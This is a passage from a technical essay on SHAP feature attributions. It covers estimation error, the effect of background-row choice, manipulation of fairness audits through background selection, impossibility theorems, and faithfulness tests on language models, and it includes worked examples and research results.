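subject to Σ φi = v(N) − v(∅). The sum leaves out the empty set and the full set. The weight w(s) is 1/[C(n, s)·s·(n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s.

In the small model, the regression minimises (φ1 − 2)² + (φ2 − 3)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 9, which gives φ1 = 4 and φ2 = 5. If Kernel SHAP sampled only the set {x1}, it would match that set's target exactly and return φ1 = 2 and φ2 = 7. Checking the sum would not reveal the error, because the regression forces the values to total 9 whichever sets are sampled.

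Such errors mostly average out over repeated runs. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, made 250 estimates of the SHAP values for one prediction in census income data. Kernel SHAP had virtually no bias, and its estimates varied much less than those of a version that is unbiased by design.

### Exact values for decision trees

A decision tree doesn't need sampled sets. Suppose there is one background row. An input that mixes the sample's values with the row's values reaches a given leaf only if the features in some set A come from the sample and those in another set B come from the row. If the leaf's output is c, and A and B contain a and b features, the Shapley formula gives

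each feature in A: c · (a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!

each feature in B: −c · a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!

The first fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the feature arrives after the rest of A and before all of B, which is when the mixed input starts to reach the leaf. The second fraction is the probability that the feature's arrival diverts the input from the leaf. Adding these amounts over all the leaves and then averaging over the background rows gives exact marginal Shapley values.

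A tree that splits each feature at 0.5 can reproduce the small model's four outputs, and the method recovers its Shapley values.

| Leaf | Output | Amount for x1 | Amount for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 13 | −6.5 | 6.5 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Sum | | 4 | 5 |

*Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022) surveys 24 such algorithms and notes that methods for specific types of model are much faster than general ones, which rely on random sampling. For trees, marginal values can be exact, but conditional values are still approximate.

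Even exact marginal values depend on the background rows. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues found that the SHAP library's tree explainer picked 100 rows at random if the user supplied more than 100, and used a different value function if the user supplied none. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the tree method implicitly assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

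### Layer-by-layer rules for neural networks

Deep SHAP divides credit one operation at a time, so the features in (x1·x2)·x3 get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

The error comes from leaving out some of the orders in which the features can be added. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1, 1) as the sample, the last feature added gets all the credit. Dividing the credit between x1·x2 and x3, and then between x1 and x2, is equivalent to averaging over the four orders that keep x1 and x2 next to each other. x3 comes last in two of these orders and gets half the credit, while x1 and x2 each come last in one and get a quarter. The Shapley value also includes the two orders with x3 in the middle, so each feature comes last in two of the six orders and gets a third of the credit.

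Sarpong and Commey classify Deep SHAP's efficiency as approximate. In this example the sum is exact because each step passes on all the credit it receives, but the individual shares are wrong. Repeating the calculation would give the same wrong shares, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy here.

| Method | Do the attributions sum to the gap? | What can change between runs |
|---|---|---|
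| Sampled orders | Yes, in every order | Orders and background rows |
| Separate sets for each feature | Approximately | Sets and background rows |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes, because the regression imposes it | Sets and background rows |
| Tree algorithm for marginal values | Yes | Background rows |
| Layer-by-layer rules | Yes, if every step passes on all its credit; otherwise approximately | Background rows |

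In each case, the gap is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the background rows used in that run.

### The leading feature can change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much these choices matter on four data sets: German Credit, Diabetes, ACS Income (US census survey data) and Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables.

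They then kept the trained model fixed and explained every test sample five times, using 100 background rows in each run. They chose the rows at random or by one of three other methods, including CTE ("compress then explain"), which selects rows that together resemble the full data set. For each method, they counted how often two runs disagreed across the ten possible pairs. The table shows their results for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP.

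| Data set | Features | Pairs with different leading features: random rows | Pairs with different leading features: CTE | Samples where the five runs didn't all agree: random rows | Samples where the five runs didn't all agree: CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |

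For each sample, Hwang and colleagues also identified the feature with the largest average absolute attribution over the five runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, that feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70.2% of runs with random rows and 80.3% with CTE.

Runs on Give Me Some Credit disagreed because they used different background rows. Ten features give 1,024 possible sets of features, and Kernel SHAP's budget was 1,024, so each run could use every set and solve the full regression for its own background. Using more background rows reduced the disagreement. The top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 random rows and in 19% with 1,600.

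German Credit has 65,536 possible feature sets, so the sampling of these sets also affects the SHAP values. Even with the whole training set as background, the top three features differed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the two neural models.

Retraining the models also changed the explanations, generally more than redrawing the background did on the two small data sets and less on the two large ones. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

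### Why a distance measure missed the problem

Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between pairs of explanations (the square root of the summed squared differences between their attributions). By this measure, the share of pairs that disagreed substantially rounded to 0% on every data set.

When attributions are close together, features can change rank between runs even if the distance between the runs is small. If two features have attributions of 0.021 and 0.020 in one run and the reverse in another, the distance is about 0.0014, but a different feature comes first. Many of the attributions on Give Me Some Credit were small, so modest changes could reorder them.

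The threshold for substantial disagreement was also high. Hwang and colleagues derived it from a model that distributes a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. With ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. Yet on Give Me Some Credit, explanations computed with random background rows differed from those computed with the full training set by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average. The 0% therefore reflects the choice of threshold as well as measure.

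A change in the top-ranked feature can make SHAP values look less stable than they are, because swapping two nearly equal features may matter little in practice. But an applicant who sees only a ranked list of reasons can't tell that the first two were almost tied. Showing each attribution with its range over several runs would make that clear.

### K-means backgrounds

One way to make runs agree is to summarise the data with K-means, which groups similar rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. The SHAP software can use these centres as background rows, after rounding each coordinate to the nearest value in the data. This changes the background distribution and therefore the quantity that SHAP estimates.

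Suppose the small model's data contain the rows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the sample is (1, 1). With a single cluster, the centre is (1/3, 1/3), which rounds to (0, 0).

| Background | Baseline prediction | Attributions of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three rows | 11.67 | 3.33, 4 |
| Random draw of (0, 0) | 10 | 4, 5 |
| Random draw of (0, 1) | 13 | 6, 0 |
| Random draw of (1, 0) | 12 | 0, 7 |
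| K-means with one cluster | 10 | 4, 5 |

Explanations from a single random row vary widely, but their average equals the result for all three rows. K-means gives 4 and 5 every time, but these values don't match the result for the full data.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, K-means again gave the most consistent results from run to run. But when Hwang and colleagues compared each run for the decision tree with an explanation that used the full training set as background, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random rows.

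Hwang and colleagues treat the K-means result as a different quantity rather than an incorrect estimate. This is reasonable if a report of the attributions describes the compressed background. But the report would mislead readers if it said the attributions compare a borrower's prediction with the average prediction for the training data.

### Comparing samples with separately drawn backgrounds

If software draws new background rows for every sample, the samples no longer share a baseline, so differences in attribution between them need the correction for unequal baselines. In the example above, suppose someone explains the sample (1, 1) first with the background row (0, 1) and then with (1, 0). Subtracting the second explanation from the first gives 6 for x1 and −7 for x2, although the sample hasn't changed. These differences sum to −1 because the prediction for the second row is 1 lower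 than for the first.

Averaging signed SHAP values over many samples reduces run-to-run variation because independent random errors tend to cancel. Mean absolute SHAP loses this benefit because it removes the signs before averaging. If a feature's attribution should be 0 but is computed as 0.5 in half the runs and −0.5 in the others, its signed average is about 0 and its mean absolute value is 0.5. Separate backgrounds can therefore make weak features look more important than they are.

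Using one fixed set of background rows for every sample restores the common zero point, but those rows may still be unrepresentative, and any peculiarity in them affects all the samples. Analysts can check for this by repeating the whole analysis with another fixed set.

### Choosing rows to hide a feature

Someone can also choose the background deliberately. Laberge and colleagues imagine an audit of a company whose model gives different average scores to two groups, such as men and women. The auditor explains one group's scores using the other group as the background. The average attributions then sum to the gap between the two averages, and the attribution for gender measures how much of that gap comes from the model's direct use of gender.

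For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a small sample of rows from each group. The auditor already has the model's predictions for everyone, and uses statistical tests to check whether the predictions for the supplied rows look like a random sample of all the predictions. Laberge and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses background rows to shrink the sensitive feature's attribution while keeping the distribution of predictions close to the full one, so the company doesn't have to alter the model.

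The attack works because inputs with the same prediction can give very different attributions when used as baselines. In the small model, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (−0.5, 1), which has the same prediction, changes the attributions at (1, 1) from 4 for x1 and 5 for x2 to 9 and 0. A test that checks only predictions can't detect this swap, and the attributions sum to 9 in both cases.

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks with samples of 200 rows. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on records of criminal offenders and bank customers, and about 50% on census income data and data on crime in US communities. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. In one example, gender went from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative.

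The attack requires the company to choose the rows, so an auditor who could draw them independently would prevent it. It also targets only marginal Shapley values, and its main form hides a single feature. But reproducing the company's numbers would not reveal the attack, since the auditor would get the same misleading attributions from the same rows.

### Estimators with error guarantees

Researchers have made more progress on errors from sampling feature sets. Kernel SHAP samples each set with a probability proportional to w(|S|), which favours very small and very large sets. Musco and Witter instead choose a set size uniformly at random from 1 to n − 1, then a random set of that size. They call the method Leverage SHAP, after leverage, a measure of how much each row matters to a regression.

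They proved that a number of model evaluations roughly proportional to n·log n is enough for a guarantee of the form

Σ (estimated φi − φi)² ≤ ε · γ · Σ φi²

with any chosen probability below 1. Here ε is the tolerance, and a smaller tolerance requires more evaluations. The factor γ measures how badly an additive explanation fits the value function. The guarantee is therefore weaker for models with strong interactions, and the estimates were also less accurate in experiments when γ was large.

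Musco and Witter tested the method on eight data sets, using tree models so that they could compute the exact values. On average, its error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimised version of Kernel SHAP. Both methods sample each set along with its complement, the set of all the other features. This pairing reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more, a larger reduction than the new sampling probabilities gave.

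*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) later gave error bounds for Kernel SHAP as well as Leverage SHAP. On the order of n·log⁴ n evaluations for Kernel SHAP, and n·log² n for Leverage SHAP, are enough for the leading error term to be a reliable guide.

Other estimators replace the regression with a more flexible model. Tree MSR, described in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits decision trees to the value function. It performs about as well as older methods with few evaluations and is often the most accurate with many, sometimes by orders of magnitude, though this depends on how well the trees fit.

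Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute a range certain to contain the exact Shapley value for a neural network. Their algorithm groups feature sets, bounds how much adding a feature can change the output within each group, and splits the groups until the range is narrow enough. In the small model, adding x1 changes the output by between 2 and 6, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. Splitting the sets into those with and without x2 gives changes of exactly 6 and 2, each weighted 1/2, so the value is 4. The number of groups can still grow exponentially with the number of features, but the method handles much larger problems than earlier exact methods for neural networks.

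All these guarantees apply to a fixed value function, and so to a fixed background. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Kernel SHAP could already evaluate every subset of features, so sampling subsets better wouldn't have made the runs agree.

### What to report with SHAP values

Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, which they do not present as an agreed standard. Under this checklist, a study that uses SHAP values should provide the following information.

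| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, its training data, and whether the values explain a logit, a probability or another output |
| 2. Features and display | How features are grouped, and whether charts show signed, absolute or rescaled values |
| 3. Baseline | The reference input, or the source and number of background rows |
| 4. Value function | Baseline, marginal or conditional |
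| 5. Sampling design | The algorithm and the number of orders or sets |
| 6. Axioms | Which properties hold for the method as used |
| 7. Approximation | Error, random seeds and variation between runs |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Problems likely to affect this case, such as correlated features |

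Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit model of 14 features, explained by the tree algorithm with 1,000 reference rows from the training data. Under item 7, they write "exact computation; no sampling error". That is true of the feature sets, but if the 1,000 rows were chosen at random, a different selection could give different values. They should also report how they chose the rows and how much the results vary with other rows. They give no measure of stability under item 9.

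Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each feature's median attribution over several runs, the range of its attributions and ranks, and how often it reaches the top three. Their example is a German Credit applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with 94% probability. Over five runs, the attribution of the applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. No feature reached the top three in at least four runs, whereas three features did for the median applicant. This applicant was an extreme case, but a single run would not have shown that the top three features were less consistent than usual.

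## Whether attributions predict the effect of changing a feature

Even an exact attribution with a well-documented baseline may not predict what would happen if a feature changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the gap between a prediction and its baseline among the features. Someone who wants a higher credit score, or who suspects that a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, is asking about the model's output for a different input.

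The two questions can have opposite answers even with one feature. Suppose a model predicts how much x units of fertiliser add to a field's yield, using the formula 6·x − x². The prediction is 8 for a field with x = 4 and 0 for the baseline, x = 0. Any method that satisfies efficiency must attribute the whole difference, +8, to x. But raising x to 5 lowers the prediction to 5, and lowering x to 3 raises it to 9. The attribution is correct, since the model does predict a better yield with 4 units than with none, but it isn't a reason to add more fertiliser.

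When a model has several features, a feature's Shapley value may differ from the effect of returning that feature to its baseline. In the two-feature model from the earlier sections, setting x1 to 0 at the sample (1, 1) lowers the prediction by 6, but the Shapley value of x1 is 4 because it averages that effect with the smaller effect x1 has when x2 is absent. *Null importance* (2026) draws the same distinction between leaving one feature out of the full model and averaging its contributions to smaller sets.

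A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model returns 1 when at least one of two alarms is on and 0 otherwise, and both are on. With both off as the baseline, each alarm has a Shapley value of 0.5, although switching off just one leaves the output at 1. Sarpong and Commey do not make this distinction when they describe marginal Shapley values as showing how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value.

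### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near a sample from the attributions alone. They treat this as a test between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The test's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a fall when the output does fall. Its specificity is the probability that it doesn't report one when the output rises. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, they proved that

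specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than guessing. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always reporting a fall gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

"Complete" means efficient, but "linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Baseline Shapley values, marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients all satisfy this. Conditional Shapley values don't when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't cover them in general. They still fail in the fertiliser example, though, because when there is only one feature, it gets the whole gap under any value function.

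The theorem makes two assumptions.

1. The feature can vary continuously around the sample, and the baseline puts some probability on values outside the range of changes that interests the user. One background row outside that range can be enough.

2. The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the behaviour near the sample, the class must include models that behave that way there and follow any simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.

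The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. The attribution of that feature is then the output at the sample minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's output away from the sample changes that average, so the attribution can take any value while the model's behaviour near the sample stays the same. The table shows three models with 0 as the baseline and 4 as the sample.

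| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Attribution at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6·x − x² | 0 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 2·x | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2·x from 3 upwards; a straight line from 16 to 6 below that | 16 | 6 | 8 | 10 | −8 |

The first two models both have an attribution of 8 but respond to x in opposite directions. If a user's rule is to predict a fall with probability p when the attribution is 8, it does so for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. The last two models have opposite attributions even though they behave identically near the sample.

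Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance over a family of models too simple for the theorem, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the attribution and the local slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. The result as printed needs a further condition, such as a baseline that averages zero. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.9, the signs disagree in only about 1% of cases, because the attribution then measures the change in the model's output over the short interval from 0.9 to 1.

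### Trained networks on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks, because models built for a proof might be unlike the ones that training produces. They used five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test samples per network.

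One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature gave a higher output on average. The other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The right answers came from 20 copies of each sample in which only that feature varied, by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the sample), sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The results were similar for changes between 1% and 50% of a feature's range. The image results are weaker evidence against attributions in general, because each task concerned a single pixel, which may barely affect the output.

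### Small changes and direct queries

Gradients can succeed at these tasks because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the sample. In the fertiliser model, the slope at x = 4 is −2.

| Change in x | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.21 |
| +1 | −2 | −3 |
| −4 (back to the baseline) | +8 | −8 |

The slope accurately predicts the effect of the smallest change but gives the wrong sign for the largest. The attribution of 8 exactly matches the effect of the largest change.

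How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients can perfectly detect whether sufficiently small changes matter. But they choose one size of change for a whole class of models, which works only if there is a limit on how fast the models' slopes can vary. Without that limit, the class could include K·x² for every K. The slope at x = 0 is always 0, but a large K can make the output change by any amount over a fixed distance.

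Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the user considers possible, measured by how well models in that set can fit random labels. Gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they are if the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small.

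Changing a feature and rerunning the model is a more reliable way to learn the effect than reading an attribution. In the fertiliser example, evaluating the model at 3 and 5 shows which direction is better. This approach also comes with guarantees if there are limits on how fast the output can vary. Suppose the output can't change by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so a dozen random queries would detect a difference more than 90% of the time.

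The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 evaluations for the same sensitivity. Queries also show only how the model responds to the values entered. If an applicant closes a credit card, several columns of the application may change at once, and the analyst has to enter all the changes to get the right answer.

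### How much the theorem counts against Shapley values

Shapley designed his values to divide a payoff, so they aren't wrong if they fail to predict the effect of changing a feature. But that doesn't justify using them to infer such effects, as people do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall survival comparison. That inference fails if a feature's effects cancel across the orders in which features are added.

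Another reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may predict better for real models. This is true of linear models, where dividing a feature's marginal Shapley value by the feature's difference from its mean gives its coefficient, which predicts the effect of any change exactly. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for decision trees in general. They define an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so an informative explanation may still leave the direction of an effect unknown.

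This reply only helps a user who knows that the model is simple, and that knowledge can make the attribution unnecessary. If a lender has built a model in which higher income never lowers the score, an applicant doesn't need a Shapley value to know that earning more won't hurt. The experiments also count against the reply, because they used ordinary training on standard data. They can't show how often attributions mislead in other settings, but anyone who wants to use SHAP for advice now has the burden of testing it on the model in question.

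Attributions may still be useful for deciding which changes to test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that developers can't test for every artefact in a data set because they can't anticipate them all. To see whether attributions would reveal one, the researchers randomised the labels of bird photographs and then altered the images in one class, for example with a watermark or a blur, so that any accurate classifier had to rely on the alteration.

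SHAP did best of five methods, placing 69% of its total absolute attribution on the altered region. That region covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have placed about 40% there. SHAP therefore located the artefact better than chance, but imprecisely.

### Learned features inside GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions for features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as a list of 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given text.

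They trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from the mean instead of zero), and tried the probes' weights as scores. Then they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

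For the neural probe, the sizes of the SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the measured effects of raising each of the 116 features were much lower.

| Scores for the neural probe | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with the signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
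| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe weights | −0.01 | No sign available |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The three attribution methods give identical scores for the linear probe, and these scores again failed to predict direction (correlation −0.05). The probe's plain weights, which are its slopes, did better (0.41).

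Even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test, because the scores explain the probe while the effects come from GPT-2. A probe can detect sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose its next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, to see whether the scores reveal something about the language model itself.

The scores in the table are also signed averages over 2,000 reviews, and averaging removes most of the information about direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets are random draws from the same data, so the difference, including its sign, is mostly sampling error. Signed SHAP values also cancel when averaged over a whole background set.

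Attributions for individual reviews kept some of the information lost by averaging. Among features that were active in a review, these attributions had a correlation with the signed effect of removing a feature of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. The averages had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44, so features with higher average attributions tended to have lower signed effects. With the neural probe, the averages predicted the size of the effect better than the individual attributions did (0.37 against 0.08), but there was no clear difference with the linear probe.

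Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 reviews by deleting the only sentiment word and another 100 by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful". They then checked whether SHAP scored the features that the edit changed higher than randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

One suggested explanation is that deleting a word makes small changes to many features, each too slight to detect. Position may also have mattered, because the attributions covered only the last token of each review, and inserted words always came just before the end, while deleted words could be anywhere. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

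### Explanations for fraud analysts

Attributions could still help people make decisions even if they predict the effect of a change poorly. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud.

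For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They then judged whether the case was risky. The study compared eight kinds of Shapley value, assigned at random, and kept the rest of the display the same. The table shows six of them.

| How absent features were filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature matched the reference |
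|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Whole background rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Rows similar to the sample (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Cases with a different prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |

The first three columns of figures are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably changed accuracy, but several made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output. Their accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a modest benefit or harm to accuracy remains possible.

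To produce explanations quickly, the study used neural networks trained to imitate Kernel SHAP. For the conditional and counterfactual values, the networks often picked a different top feature from Kernel SHAP's (last column). These two kinds of explanation raised participants' confidence most, and participants could not have known that they were less accurate.

Standard measures of explanation quality didn't predict what participants found helpful. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use. Measures of how the output changes after important features are removed didn't predict higher clarity or confidence either, but they may still be useful for checking whether an explanation describes the model.

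### Removing words from a language model's input

Similar tests on language models measure how much the output changes when the words that an attribution method scores highly are removed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in two existing tests. Both blank out words at random, using each word's attribution score as its probability of being kept, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores preserved the output better (0.132 against 0.089).

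Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, and repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95%. They tested two left-to-right language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three classification and two text-generation data sets. The table gives averages over the five data sets, and higher is better in every column.

| Scores | Keeping important words: Llama | Keeping important words: Mistral | Removing important words: Llama | Removing important words: Mistral |
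|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |

All three methods beat random scores at choosing words to keep, by similar margins. They had almost no advantage at choosing words to remove on Mistral. On Llama, both gradient methods beat random scores on average at choosing words to remove, but did slightly worse on the two sets of film reviews. Any advantage appeared mainly when the test kept or removed more than half the words, so the few highest-scoring words were not a dependable guide. The comparison did not include SHAP.

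The flaw also affects other published comparisons. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports poor results for integrated gradients and attention on the uncorrected tests, so some of the difference between methods may come from how many words each one kept.

The choice of which model output to explain also matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scored each token by how much a small change to its vector could alter either the model's whole set of next-word probabilities or its certainty. In token-removal tests on six language models and two data sets, these scores beat integrated gradients and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set, although they don't target the particular word being predicted. A method may therefore do well on a removal test because it finds words the model needs in general, rather than the reasons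 for one specific answer.

Attributions seem to work best when a few words determine the output. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), altering the tokens that plain gradients ranked highest fixed 96.7% of 60 language-model errors. Two methods that pass relevance scores back through the layers reached 100%. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested gradient and attention methods on Llama-3.1-8B by masking the top-ranked tokens. These methods did much worse on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, than on questions that depend on a few key words.
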